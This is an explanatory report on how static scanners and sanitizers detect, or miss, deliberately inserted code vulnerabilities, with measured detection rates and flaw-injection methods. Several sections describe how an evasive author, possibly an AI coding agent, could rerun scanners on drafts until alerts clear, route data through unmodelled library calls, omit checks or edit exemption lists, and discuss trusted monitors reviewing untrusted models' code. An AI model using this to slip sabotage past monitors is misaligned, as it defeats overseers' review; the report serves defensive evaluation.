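# Static analysis and security scanners against deliberately inserted vulnerabilities

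## Scanners, sanitizers and three kinds of flaw

A static scanner looks for vulnerabilities in code without running it. Two widely used scanners are CodeQL, the engine behind GitHub's code scanning, and Semgrep. With a compiler sanitizer, the compiler adds checks to a program as it builds it, and the program then reports certain errors when they occur at run time. AddressSanitizer, a common sanitizer that comes with the LLVM project's Clang compiler, detects errors in the use of memory. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, call static analysis the most popular technique for validating security properties. Many projects use a scanner as a gate, so that an alert (one warning about one place or path in the code) can stop a change from merging.

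Programmers built these tools to catch mistakes. A deliberately inserted vulnerability is harder to catch, because its author may know which tools will run and choose a form of the flaw that they miss. That author could be a dishonest employee, an outside contributor or, now, an AI model that writes code.

### One function and three ways to check it

The C function below is shortened from an example in *Uncontrolled data used in OS command*, GitHub's documentation page for one of CodeQL's checks.

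```c
void show_user(char *name) {   /* name comes from the command line */
    char command[1000];
    sprintf(command, "userinfo -v \"%s\"", name);
    system(command);
}
```

The call to `sprintf` inserts the user's input into a line of text in `command`, and `system` passes that line to the operating system's shell. The programmer expects a name such as `alice`, but if someone types a closing quotation mark, a semicolon and a second command, the shell runs the second command too. MITRE's *CWE-78* defines this weakness, called OS command injection. It is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of recurring kinds of software defect.

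A static scanner would examine the route from `name` to `system`. CodeQL's check uses taint tracking, which follows untrusted data from where it enters (the source) to a dangerous operation (the sink), and raises an alert because nothing on the way escapes the special characters. No one has to run the program or think of a hostile name. According to MITRE, such a tool may raise a false alarm because it doesn't detect that the code already validates its input, or it may miss a command that a custom function or third-party library runs indirectly, especially when it has no access to the library's code. For such calls, scanners depend on library models, which are hand-written summaries of how data passes through a function.

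A sanitizer checks for different errors. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation lists those the tool detects, including reading or writing outside a block of memory and using memory after the program has freed it. The list does not cover what a shell does with a string. The function also has a memory error. The fixed text, the quotation marks and the terminating zero take up 15 of the 1,000 bytes in `command`, so any name longer than 985 characters runs past the end. If a test supplies such a name, AddressSanitizer stops the program and prints an error, and LLVM does not expect false alarms from it. But AddressSanitizer reports nothing when a test supplies a 30-character name that makes the shell delete files, because every memory access in that run is valid.

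A human reviewer would want to know who can supply `name` and what rights the program runs with, neither of which the function shows. If only someone who already has a shell on the same machine can supply it, and the program runs with that person's own rights, the injection gains them very little. If the program runs with administrator rights or sits behind a web page, the injection may give an attacker control of the whole machine. A reviewer might also ask why the program needs a shell at all, since MITRE advises using library calls instead of external processes where possible. GitHub's corrected version of the example first passes the name through an encoding routine. GitHub describes the result as safe on the assumption that the routine is correct, which a reviewer can check by reading the routine. MITRE rates manual review as highly effective against this weakness, provided the reviewer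 can examine every potentially vulnerable operation in the time available.

### Accidental, injected and evasive flaws

The function doesn't show why the escaping is missing. If the programmer forgot it, the vulnerability is an accidental flaw. If a tester removed the escaping to see whether scanners would notice, the vulnerability is an injected flaw, meaning one inserted to test tools but not designed to defeat any particular tool. An evasive flaw is also deliberate, but its author shapes it so that a tool will miss it. The function as printed would be a poor evasive flaw because it is CodeQL's own textbook example.

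Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, sorted 50 documented flaws by how they had entered a system, because they thought the remedy depended on the origin. If most flaws are accidental, more code review and testing may work reasonably well. They thought these measures "much less likely to help" against malicious flaws, for which they suggested hiring more trustworthy programmers and doing more penetration testing. They also expected that analysts could usually tell the two kinds apart. That was reasonable for their own collection, because its ten malicious cases were programs that aren't written by accident. Nine were Trojan horses, seven of them self-replicating, and one was a logic bomb. But a missing input check can be either malicious or careless, and Landwehr and colleagues class it as a validation error, their largest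 group of inadvertent flaws, with ten cases.

Testers inject flaws because a single program rarely contains enough known vulnerabilities for statistics, although those are realistic and have known locations. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) describes an evaluation of static scanners by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The evaluators found 49 known vulnerabilities in an old version of Wireshark, a network analyzer, and added 26 of their own. For SQLite, a database engine, they had no known bugs and used 30 injected ones, which they made with an automatic tool from GrammaTech. They wanted each injected bug to sit in the program's existing data flow, leave normal behavior unchanged and trigger only on a narrow set of inputs. It also had to look like a human programmer's work and come with an input that proved it was real.

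Most of that list would also suit a saboteur, but it includes no step in which someone runs the scanners and keeps the bugs they miss. GrammaTech instead advertises that its test cases neither favor nor disfavor any bug-finding technique. Even so, the scanners in NIST's evaluation found injected bugs at a different rate from existing ones, which Delaitre and colleagues take as a sign that the injected bugs need to be better. Results on injected flaws are therefore an uncertain guide to accidental ones, and there is even less reason to apply them to evasive ones.

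A flaw can also take a form that a scanner misses without anyone intending it. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026), which tests CodeQL on JavaScript packages, describes three kinds of author who might produce such code: an automated assistant that fixes alerts, a developer who keeps editing until the alert clears, and a contributor who deliberately keeps the vulnerability. All three can exploit or stumble into the same weakness in the workflow, which accepts a clean scan (one with no relevant alert) as evidence of a repair. Only the deliberate contributor's flaw is evasive in the sense used here; the other two are accidental, though the scanner misses them for the same reason. An experiment with an honest assistant that sees alerts therefore also gives some evidence about a dishonest one with the same information.

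### Why intent changes the odds

Scanner rules largely describe mistakes that people have already made. For example, *QLCoder* (2025) presents an AI agent that writes new CodeQL queries from the published records of known vulnerabilities, on the grounds that existing query suites cover too little. Hermann and colleagues surveyed 246 static analyzers and found that together they could detect 161 of the weakness types in the CWE catalogue, but that most concentrated on a few familiar ones, such as injection and memory errors. This concentration makes sense for accidental flaws, because programmers repeat mistakes and a rule written for a past mistake will probably catch some future ones.

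An author trying to evade scanners does not need to repeat anyone else's flaw. Many different flaws might achieve the outcome the author wants, such as a way to run commands on a server, and only one of them has to get past the scanners.

Suppose a scanner reports 90% of flaws, and an author has ten candidate flaws, any of which would serve. An author who picks one without testing it has a 10% chance of getting it past the scanner, but one who can run the scanner on all ten first has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one that it misses, if the misses are independent.

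Assuming independence favors the author, because ten variants of the same missing escape would probably trigger the same rule. In the extreme case, where the scanner reports either all ten or none, the chance drops back to 10%. But the author can choose dissimilar candidates, including kinds of flaw for which the scanner has no rules. The main limits on the author seem to be that the flaw must work and must look reasonable to whoever reads the change.

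### What the author may know or control

The 10% and the 65% in that example describe the same scanner and the same ten flaws. The only difference is what the author can find out, so any detection rate for planted flaws needs a statement of what their author knew. Five cases are worth separating:

- The author knows nothing about the tool, perhaps not even that one will run.
- The author knows the tool's name.
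- The author knows its rules, including its library models.
- The author sees its alerts on each draft and can revise.
- The author controls its configuration: which checks run, and on which code.

Anyone who knows a scanner's name can often look up its rules. GitHub's page for the command-injection check explains what the check looks for, gives an unsafe and a safe example, and links to the query's source code. A project that writes private rules reveals less. An AI author may have seen the public rules in training, but perhaps not thoroughly, since *QLCoder* describes query languages as "low-resource", meaning that models have had little text in them to learn from. To compensate, the *QLCoder* agent uses a searchable database of CodeQL queries and documentation.

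Cao and colleagues study a code author who can see a scanner's alerts but not its rules. Their rewriting model receives the source, sink and path that CodeQL reported, but cannot read or change the queries, library models or configuration. As a control, the same model edits the same functions without the alert. They regard the resulting success rates as a lower bound, since an author who could read the library models could target gaps in them.

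AI authors already routinely have access to scanner alerts. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025), GitHub's own coding agent scans its new code with CodeQL and tries to resolve any problems found before finishing its work. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) extends this to outside agents, including Claude and OpenAI Codex. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) introduces a later tool that proposes a fix for an existing alert, reruns the original analysis to confirm that the alert has closed, and only then opens a pull request (a proposed change that waits for review). This is a sensible way to remove accidental flaws, but it would also let an evasive author test each draft.

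The author of a change usually doesn't control how the checks are configured, but may control part of it. In GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026), checks such as CodeQL are on by default for the coding agent, and a repository's administrators control whether to switch them off. LLVM documents ways to exempt a function from AddressSanitizer's checks in the source code itself, and to exempt whole files through a list that the compiler reads. Anyone who can edit the source code or the list therefore controls some of the configuration. A change that adds or edits these exemptions deserves its own review, because a lack of warnings afterwards may only mean that a check did not run.

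### Recall, precision and false alarm rate

Three measures recur in the evidence. Recall is the share of the flaws in the code that a tool reports. Delaitre and colleagues calculate it as true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives, which are the flaws the tool missed. Precision is the share of a tool's alerts that are correct, calculated as true positives divided by true positives plus false positives. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless code changes that trigger an alert.

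The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 code changes. Each change has at most one flaw and one alert, and any alert on a flawed change points to the actual flaw.

| | Alert | Clean scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change with a flaw | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Harmless change | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

Recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false alarm rate is 98 out of 980, or 10%. Precision is 12 out of 110, or about 11%, so roughly eight in nine alerts are wrong even though the tool flags only one in ten harmless changes.

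Precision depends heavily on how common flaws are. If 200 of the 1,000 changes had flaws, a tool with the same recall and false alarm rate would produce 120 correct alerts and 80 false ones, raising its precision to 60%. Delaitre and colleagues point to an extreme case in artificial test suites, where a tool that flagged everything would still have 50% precision if flawed and sound code appeared in equal numbers.

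Evasion affects only the table's row for flawed code. An author who revises flawed code until the alert disappears moves cases from the 12 flagged to the 8 missed, which lowers recall. The number of false alarms on harmless changes stays at 98.

The reviewer who receives these alerts may be a model. In AI control research, a trusted monitor is a model that its developers believe is not scheming (secretly working against them), and it rates how suspicious the output of a more capable, untrusted model is. *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes arrangements in which code above a suspicion threshold is handled differently, for example by having the trusted model rewrite it. The agenda also lists vulnerability detection among the skills that trusted monitors need to improve.

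## How static scanners reach a verdict and what they cannot see

The value of an alert or a clean scan to a reviewer, whether a person or a trusted monitor, depends on how the scanner examined the code. Semgrep compares code with patterns, while CodeQL turns it into a database and queries it. Both use taint tracking for command injection, so one short function can show where they agree and differ.

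```python
def ping(request):                   # handles a web request
    ip = request.POST.get("ip")      # text that the visitor typed
    subprocess.run("ping " + ip, shell=True)
```

The visitor can use a semicolon to add a second command, as in the earlier C function. The Python function is adapted from a test case that Semgrep publishes with one of its rules for Django, a Python web framework.

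### Semgrep: rules that look like code

Semgrep parses the source into a syntax tree, which records the structure of the code (this is a call, these are its arguments) and ignores its layout. A rule contains patterns that look much like the code they should find. One example in Semgrep's *Rule pattern syntax* is `requests.get(..., verify=False, ...)`, which matches any `requests.get` call that fetches a web page with certificate checking turned off, wherever that argument appears. The three dots stand for any sequence of items, and a name such as `$X` stands for any one expression. If `$X` appears twice in a pattern, both must match the same code. Semgrep also recognizes some code that looks different but means the same, such as a function imported under another name or a constant stored in a variable.

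Such a pattern finds a dangerous call but doesn't establish whether a visitor controls the argument. Taint rules check for that control. According to Semgrep's *Taint analysis overview*, every taint rule needs patterns for sources and sinks. It may also have patterns for sanitizers, which make the data safe, and propagators, which are extra ways for taint to spread.

The rule that covers the example is Semgrep's *python.django.security.injection.command.subprocess-injection.subprocess-injection*. Its source is a function parameter named `request`, the usual name in Django code. Its sinks are calls to Python's `subprocess` module, except those that run a fixed string or a list starting with a fixed program name. The rule then puts back lists that start with a shell or a Python interpreter, because those programs can run their arguments as code. With this rule, the analysis of the example has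 four steps:

1. `request` matches the source pattern, so Semgrep marks it as tainted.
2. The taint passes through `request.POST` and the call to `get`, and the assignment carries it to `ip`.
3. The `+` operator carries it to the combined string.
4. The combined string is an argument of `subprocess.run`, which matches the sink pattern. No sanitizer stands in between, so Semgrep raises an alert and shows the route.

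Semgrep's original test case lacks `shell=True` but is also marked as code that should trigger the rule. Without that argument, Python on Linux starts no shell and looks for a program whose name is the entire string, so the injection would normally fail. The rule matches the form of the call, so a reviewer still has to work out whether an attack is possible.

Semgrep treats any expression that matches a sanitizer pattern as safe without testing whether it works, so the accuracy of its verdict depends on the rule author's judgment about that operation.

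### CodeQL: a database and queries

GitHub's *About CodeQL* divides an analysis into three steps: creating a database, running queries against it and interpreting the results. For compiled languages, CodeQL can monitor the normal build and copy each source file the compiler processes, along with information about its syntax, names and types. For interpreted languages such as Python, it reads the source directly. The database for a Java program has one table with a row for every expression and another with a row for every statement. When CodeQL works from a monitored build, files left out of the build don't enter the database, so a clean scan is no evidence about them.

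Security queries mostly work on a data flow graph. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* describes the graph's nodes as program elements that carry values at run time, and its edges as the ways values can move between them. In the expression `x || y`, an edge runs from `x` to the whole expression because the expression may take the value of `x`. An `if` statement carries no value, so it has no node. Plain data flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same. Taint tracking adds edges to values derived from the original, so if `x` is tainted, `y = x + 1` makes `y` tainted too.

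A query's author specifies the sources and sinks. GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in C#* also lists two optional parts: barriers, which block the flow, and additional flow steps. Barriers work like Semgrep's sanitizers. For example, one CodeQL query for Python shell commands treats a call to `shlex.quote`, a standard function that escapes text for the shell, as a sanitizer (GitHub, *Module UnsafeShellCommandConstruction*).

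GitHub's *Uncontrolled command line* describes the query for the example. The request is a source because its contents arrive over the network. CodeQL's models of Django and of Python's own types supply the step through `get`, and an ordinary data-flow edge leads to `ip`. Plain data flow would stop at the `+` because the combined string is a different value from `ip`, but taint tracking has an edge there. The string then reaches `subprocess.run` without passing a barrier, so CodeQL raises an alert. GitHub's safe version of similar code uses the visitor's text only to choose from a fixed table of commands, and Semgrep's rule also accepts that fix.

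The two tools can still differ in what they treat as untrusted. According to GitHub's *Customizing Library Models for Python*, only data from the network is untrusted by default. Command-line arguments, local files, environment variables and database reads are in an optional group. Until someone enables that group, this query would therefore normally not flag a Python program that builds a shell command from its command-line arguments. The default makes sense for a web service, but less so for a tool that runs with administrator rights on a shared machine.

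### What both tools compute

Taint tracking in either tool amounts to searching a graph for a path. Let S be the set of sources, T the sinks, B the barriers, and E the edges. The scanner raises an alert if it finds a path v₀, v₁, …, vₙ such that v₀ is in S, vₙ is in T, every pair (vᵢ, vᵢ₊₁) is in E, and no vᵢ is in B.

A scanner can miss a real flow if S lacks the place where the data enters, T lacks the dangerous operation, E lacks even one edge along the path, or B contains a step that doesn't make the data safe. False alarms have the opposite causes, such as an edge in E that the running program never uses or a working check that is missing from B.

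People write most of S, T and B by hand, and even one kind of flaw in one language takes many entries. Semgrep's *Python command injection* has separate rules for the `subprocess` module, the `os` module's command functions, functions that spawn or replace a process, and their asynchronous counterparts. If a program runs commands through some other library, the scanner doesn't treat those calls as sinks until someone adds them.

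An alert doesn't show every route the search could find. Semgrep prints one route to a sink even when there are several, and Cao and colleagues explain that CodeQL attaches at most four by default. Blocking the displayed routes may leave another open, so the code needs a new scan after a repair.

The tools also differ in how far they follow data through a program. If a programmer moves the `subprocess.run` line from the example into a helper function and passes `ip` to it, CodeQL's global analysis follows the value through the call. The free edition of Semgrep tracks taint only within one function, so it doesn't connect the source in one function to the sink in the other. A separate Semgrep rule that looks for `shell=True` could still flag the helper, but it would flag it whether or not a visitor can reach the helper.

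Semgrep's developers say they chose this limit in exchange for speed. They intend the free edition to catch what a good senior engineer would catch in code review, and say it isn't designed to find a problem that runs through 300 calls. The paid edition follows taint between functions, and between files for some languages. Tracking between files takes more memory, and Semgrep recommends at least 8 GB per processor core.

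### Calls into code that the scanner does not analyze

Even a scanner that follows every call within a project reaches calls into the standard library and third-party packages. It may not have the code for these libraries, or may take too long to analyze it. CodeQL fills these gaps with library models.

A model can be one line long, like GitHub's example for Python's `sorted` function, which specifies that taint on the first argument passes to the return value. In a similar entry for `re.compile`, which prepares a search pattern, the argument ends up unchanged in one attribute of the result. Each entry names a function, an input, an output and the kind of flow. The kind is "value" if the data stays the same and "taint" if the output is derived from it. Other entries add sources and sinks.

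In CodeQL's JavaScript analysis, which Cao and colleagues describe, a call to a function without a model passes on no taint. If untrusted text passes through such a function, CodeQL stops tracking it, even though the text still reaches the sink when the program runs. The alternatives are to analyze every library, which is slow, or to let every unmodeled call pass on taint, which would cause many false alarms.

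Semgrep does the opposite with these calls by default. When it has no definition for a function, it treats the output as tainted if any argument is, according to Semgrep's *Advanced taint analysis techniques*. Semgrep's documentation warns that this can be noisy, and a rule's author can switch it off. The default covers only data that the function returns. If a program adds a visitor's text to a set and later takes an element out, Semgrep needs a propagator that carries the taint from the added text to the set, and custom propagators are a feature of the paid edition. Both tools therefore depend on hand-written descriptions of libraries, though at different points.

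The more library calls a flow passes through, the more likely it is that the scanner lacks a suitable model for one of them. If the scanner had a suitable model for each call with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it would follow the whole flow 77% of the time through five calls (0.95⁵) and 60% through ten. These numbers are only illustrative, and real gaps are not independent, because tool makers model popular libraries first.

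A model may also cover only part of what a function does, describing one output but not another, or applying only to calls of a particular form. Some models belong to a single query, so CodeQL may track data through a function when checking for one weakness but not when checking for another. A list of supported libraries is therefore a poor guide to coverage. In Cao and colleagues' test, most of the rewrites that stopped CodeQL from raising an alert used functions that it already models, but only in part.

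Projects can add their own models. GitHub's *Create and work with CodeQL packs* describes model packs, which cover libraries that CodeQL doesn't support by default and are available as a preview for languages including C, Java and Python. Adding models is probably most worthwhile for a company's internal libraries, because no outside tool maker will model those.

### Why no scanner can be exact

Better models would remove many errors, but they cannot remove them all. Rice's theorem, from 1953, applies to questions about what a program does when it runs, not what its text looks like. No procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

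No scanner can correctly judge every program for command injection. Any program P that only does calculations can be placed inside a larger program that runs P to the end and then passes a visitor's text to a shell. The visitor can inject a command only if P finishes, so a scanner that was always right about the larger program would also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. The difficulty can also arise with ordinary code. When Semgrep's developers planned its analysis across files, they noted that something as common as two variables referring to the same data can make it impossible to work out whether a program will halt.

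The theorem still allows a scanner to be right about most programs that people write, or to make only one kind of mistake. A sound analysis reports every doubtful case as a possible flaw, so within its assumptions it misses nothing but raises false alarms. Sound tools exist, mostly for narrower classes of flaws. A tool could instead report only what it can prove to be a flaw, and miss more flaws as a result.

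Many practical analyzers lie in between. Researchers call an analysis "soundy" if it is sound for most of a language but deliberately leaves out some hard features, such as code that a program generates and executes while running. If the tool's makers list these exceptions, users can at least tell which code the guarantee doesn't cover.

Neither scanner fits this description neatly. Cao and colleagues report that CodeQL's engine rarely loses track of taint in ordinary JavaScript, but its rule for unmodeled library calls is a large exception. Semgrep's *Dataflow analysis engine overview* states that the tool does not guarantee soundness. Semgrep ignores the effects of functions that run text as code, and it may miss cases in which two names refer to the same data. It also raises false alarms because it considers every path through a function, including impossible ones. When it meets a language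 construct it doesn't support, it skips it and continues, so a scan that finishes normally may not have covered all the code. Semgrep documents these choices, whereas Hermann and colleagues found that many of the 246 analyzers they surveyed came with no documentation of their limitations.

The misses described so far come from gaps such as a missing library model, which someone could often fill with a few lines. An author trying to evade a scanner would find these gaps long before reaching an undecidable problem, so Rice's theorem is of little practical use to them.

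### Flaws sorted by what a scanner would need

Scanners most easily report dangerous patterns present in the code, such as a call that turns off certificate checking or a password written into the source. A scanner needs only a rule for the pattern and can judge the code largely by looking at one place. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) agree in *SPLASH*, a study of insecure code written by language models, that static analyzers excel at finding such patterns.

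Injection flaws require more analysis, because a shell call may be safe with one argument and dangerous with another. The scanner has to identify a source, a sink and every link between them, across all the functions and libraries the data passes through. If its graph is missing a link, it does not report the flaw.

Static scanners have more trouble with missing checks, because a rule often has no text to match. In one example from Rahman and colleagues, a model's code hashes passwords (scrambles them irreversibly) before storing them but omits the salt, a random addition that makes stolen hashes harder to crack. The code works, and the hashing line would be acceptable for many other purposes. Four analyzers in the study, including Semgrep but not CodeQL, gave a matching alert on only 15% of the insecure programs and on 12% of the secure ones.

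Scanners can find some missing checks, though. Command injection is a missing check, and taint tracking finds it because in almost all programs, untrusted text must not reach a shell without escaping. Semgrep can similarly look for functions that open a file and finish without closing it. In both cases, the rule's author can specify in advance what code should be present and where. It is much harder to specify which pages of a particular website should require a login.

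The last kind of flaw violates an intention that the code doesn't state. The check is there, but it is the wrong one:

```python
def delete_invoice(request, invoice_id):
    invoice = Invoice.objects.get(id=invoice_id)
    if request.user.is_authenticated:
        invoice.delete()
```

A function that lets any logged-in user delete any invoice may be what the owner wants in a small office tool where all the staff share the invoices, but it is a serious vulnerability in a service with thousands of customers. The function's code is the same in both cases, so a scanner that reads only the code can't give the right verdict in both.

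A scanner can flag a cryptographic algorithm that experts have abandoned, or a key shorter than a published minimum. But it won't flag a parameter that meets the minimum and still provides less protection than the design requires. To find that weakness, someone has to compare the code with the design.

Better code analysis doesn't fully solve this, because the necessary information isn't in the code. Rahman and colleagues used some security tests that enforced requirements the programming task had never mentioned. On those tasks, every method that judged the code alone did poorly, including asking a language model for a yes-or-no answer.

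A project can make some flaws easier for a scanner to detect by writing its intentions as custom rules. For example, if every function that deletes customer data must call a particular permission check, a short rule can look for functions that don't. The rule would catch a missing call, but not an error in the check itself.

### Misses on honest code and choices for an evasive author

All these limits cause scanners to miss vulnerabilities in honest code. Cao and colleagues point out that when CodeQL misses a vulnerability in a program they rewrote, it would also have missed it if someone had written the program that way from the start. But an evasive author can also look for gaps that honest code rarely reaches, which tool makers are less likely to have noticed and filled.

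The limits differ in how much choice they offer such an author.

| Limit | Effect on honest code | Choice for an evasive author | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of paths that can never happen | False alarms | Almost none, since the error is toward reporting | More precise analysis |
| Incomplete lists of sources and sinks | Misses on unusual inputs and operations | Where data enters and which operation it reaches | More rules, and local sources where they matter |
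| Lost links between functions, through libraries or between names for the same data | Misses, mainly on long routes | Which route the data takes | Analysis across files, more library models |
| No general rule for a missing check | Misses on much ordinary code | Which check to omit | Custom rules for the project |
| Intentions that the code does not state | Misses wherever code and policy differ | Which policy to break | Tests and reviewers with access to the policy |

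An author can exploit a lost link only if they know about it or can find it by trial and error. Code that uses one may not look odd to a reviewer, because ordinary programs call library functions all the time. But the defender can add the missing model or use a stronger engine, and each repair also stops later authors from exploiting that link.

Omitting a check or weakening an access rule requires much less knowledge of the scanner. An author who has never seen the scanner's rules can reasonably guess that none of them covers this company's policy on invoices. Seeing the alerts would help the author little, because the first draft will probably produce none. More library models wouldn't help the defender either.

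The assigned task does constrain this author. Someone changing how a page displays dates has no natural reason to edit the rule for deleting invoices, and a reviewer would probably ask about it. But writing the permission system gives the author many opportunities to change rules like that one, and a clean scan of that work is weak evidence that the permissions are right. For those changes, the reviewer needs the policy itself, in enough detail to compare with the code line by line.

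## Detection rates on accidental and injected flaws

The limits of static scanners suggest which flaws they will miss, but not how many. To measure how many, testers have to know where the flaws are. They can locate accidental flaws by having people read the code, or by using old versions of software whose vulnerabilities have since become public. They already know where injected flaws are because they chose the locations.

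A detection rate also needs a baseline, which is the share of all programs the tool flags. A tool that flags 40% of programs at random will flag about 40% of the vulnerable ones, so 40% recall at that flag rate is no better than chance.

### Accidental flaws in code from a language model

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation and Vulnerability Detection* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compares CodeQL and Semgrep with human reviewers on 1,080 Python programs. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote ten programs for each of 108 tasks, criticizing and revising its own drafts. Each task tests for one weakness. One reviewer checked every program for that weakness, and a second independently checked one program per task. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

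The reviewers found 39% of the programs vulnerable. These flaws are accidental, since nobody asked the model for insecure code.

| | Programs flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 20% | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 40% | 54% | 52% |
| Both tools agree on a flaw | about 15% | 30% | 76% |

A tool that flagged programs at random would have 39% precision, and its recall would equal the share of programs it flagged. Both scanners beat that baseline, but not by much. CodeQL flagged a fifth of the programs and found a third of the vulnerable ones. Semgrep found more, but its false alarm rate on secure programs works out at about 32%, against about 11% for CodeQL.

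Semgrep's misses and false alarms happened to cancel out, so it passed 60% of the programs as secure, close to the reviewers' 61%. Comparing only these totals would have hidden its errors. Researchers who use scanners to measure the security of AI-written code risk missing such errors too. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed nine papers on secure code generation from 2025 and found that four relied on scanners with no manual inspection.

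Together, the two scanners found about 58% of the vulnerable programs (34% + 54% − 30% found by both), four points more than Semgrep alone. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 70%. The two tools tend to miss the same flaws, so adding a second scanner helps less than its own recall suggests.

Both scanners passed a program that redirects visitors to another address after checking the address against a text pattern. The pattern is too loose, and the code never checks the host name itself. GPT-4o also repeatedly presented this program as secure. It identified the problem only after the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects, which send visitors to an attacker's site.

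The reviewers looked only for the weakness that each task was designed to test. Both scanners often reported other weaknesses, and nobody checked whether those alerts were correct. Some programs counted as secure may therefore contain a different flaw, which could make some of the supposed false alarms correct.

### Known flaws in WordPress plugins

Small programs written for an exercise are fairly easy to analyze because data travels only a short way through them. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel et al., 2026) instead used old versions of four plugins for WordPress, which runs more than 40% of websites. The plugins ranged from 12,000 to 352,000 lines of PHP. Each contained a flaw that became public in September or October 2025 and that an attacker could exploit without logging in. The researchers confirmed that all four attacks worked.

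The first flaw was an SQL injection, in which a visitor's text changes a database query. The second was a path traversal, which gives access to files outside the intended folder. The third let a visitor store a script that runs in other people's browsers, and the fourth let an attacker run code on the server.

Neef and colleagues scanned the plugins with the free edition of Semgrep, using its rule sets for PHP, WordPress and security audits. Semgrep raised 19 alerts, but none identified any of the four known flaws. It raised no alerts on the plugin with the SQL injection. One likely reason is that the free edition doesn't follow data from one function to another. Neef and colleagues add that custom or more advanced rules might have done better.

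Four flaws are too few to estimate a rate. A scanner that finds 30% of such flaws would miss all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴), and one that finds half would miss them all about 6% of the time. The result is good evidence against high recall, but it doesn't distinguish low recall from zero.

### Scanners compared with language models

The WordPress experiment mainly tested six language models, which worked as agents with access to a plugin's whole source code. Each model made 60 attempts, running five prompts three times on each of the four plugins. Claude Opus 4.6 found the known flaw in 63% of its attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight MiniMax M2.5 found it in 47% or 48%, and two Qwen models in 35% and 37%. Newer models have since replaced the commercial ones, so current rates are probably higher.

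No model found the stored-script flaw in 90 attempts. The plugin escapes the visitor's text and then modifies the escaped text, which makes it dangerous again. According to their reasoning logs, models that examined this code saw the escaping and concluded that an attack was impossible. A taint-tracking scanner can miss this kind of flaw for the same reason if it stops following data at a barrier such as an escaping function. The flaw also requires a setting that is off by default, which may have led some models to skip the code.

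On the other three flaws, Opus succeeded in 38 of 45 attempts, or 84%. Most models were inconsistent, however, finding a flaw in one run and missing it in another with the same prompt. Two of the five prompts named the right type of vulnerability, and these generally worked better. The precision is unknown because the researchers checked only whether the known flaws were among the models' more than 1,600 findings.

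Gnieciak and Szandala (2025), in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, ran three scanners and three language models on ten C# projects containing 63 flaws, including SQL injections, hardcoded passwords, weak encryption and outdated libraries. The abstract calls the projects "real-world", but the methods section describes projects prepared for the analysis, each with three to ten files and a random number of vulnerabilities. This description fits injected flaws better than accidental ones. The percentages below pool the counts from all ten projects.

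| | Correct findings | All findings | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SonarQube | 13 | 15 | 21% | 87% |
| CodeQL | 21 | 26 | 33% | 81% |
| Snyk Code | 42 | 57 | 67% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 74 | 87% | 74% |
| Mistral Large | 48 | 61 | 76% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52 | 70 | 83% | 74% |

The language models clearly had better recall. Which group had better precision depends on how precision is calculated. Gnieciak and Szandala calculate it for each project and average the ten results, counting a project as zero if the tool raised no alerts or only wrong ones. By that method CodeQL's precision is 63% and GPT-4.1's is 76%. But this gives a tool that raises no alerts the same score as one whose alerts are all false. When the counts are pooled across projects, CodeQL has higher precision.

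The test also suited the models because each project, at about 3,000 to 5,300 characters, fitted into one prompt, and the prompt listed most of the types of flaw in the projects. The models had weaknesses too, including reporting up-to-date libraries as obsolete. They named the right file for each flaw but consistently gave the wrong location within it, which would slow down anyone checking their findings.

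CodeQL's recall was almost the same here as on the GPT-4o programs (33% and 34%). This is probably a coincidence, since the languages, the types of flaw and the ways the flaws arose all differed.

### How testers inject flaws

Testers can inject as many flaws as they like, but making them realistic is hard. STONESOUP, a US intelligence research program, produced 7,770 test cases by inserting vulnerable snippets into 16 open-source programs. Delaitre and colleagues object that the snippets were unrelated to the surrounding program's data and control flow, so the flaws did not resemble programmers' mistakes. Later tools build the flaw into the program's data flow.

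EvilCoder uses static analysis to find routes from user-controlled data to dangerous operations, then weakens or removes the security checks along them. The results look much like forgotten checks, but EvilCoder supplies no inputs to prove that attacks work, so some of the flaws may not be real. The method may also bias tests in favor of static scanners, because it can only place flaws on routes that static analysis can follow.

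LAVA runs the program and tracks where each part of the input goes. It looks for input data that has not influenced the program's decisions and is available at a point where a memory error could occur. It then adds code that causes the error when this data has a particular value. LAVA can make thousands of flaws in minutes, each with an input that triggers it. However, the added code makes the data flow somewhat unnatural, and few programmers would accidentally compare data with a "magic" value. Delaitre and colleagues consider LAVA well suited to testing fuzzers, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs.

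GrammaTech's Bug-Injector, which NIST used for SQLite, relies on templates. Kashyap, Ruchti and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation*, describe how it works:

1. It modifies the program to record the values of its variables at every statement.
2. It runs the program's tests and stores these records.
3. It searches them for a moment when the values meet a template's conditions.
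4. It inserts the template's code at that point, using the program's own variables, and checks the result with the test that led there.

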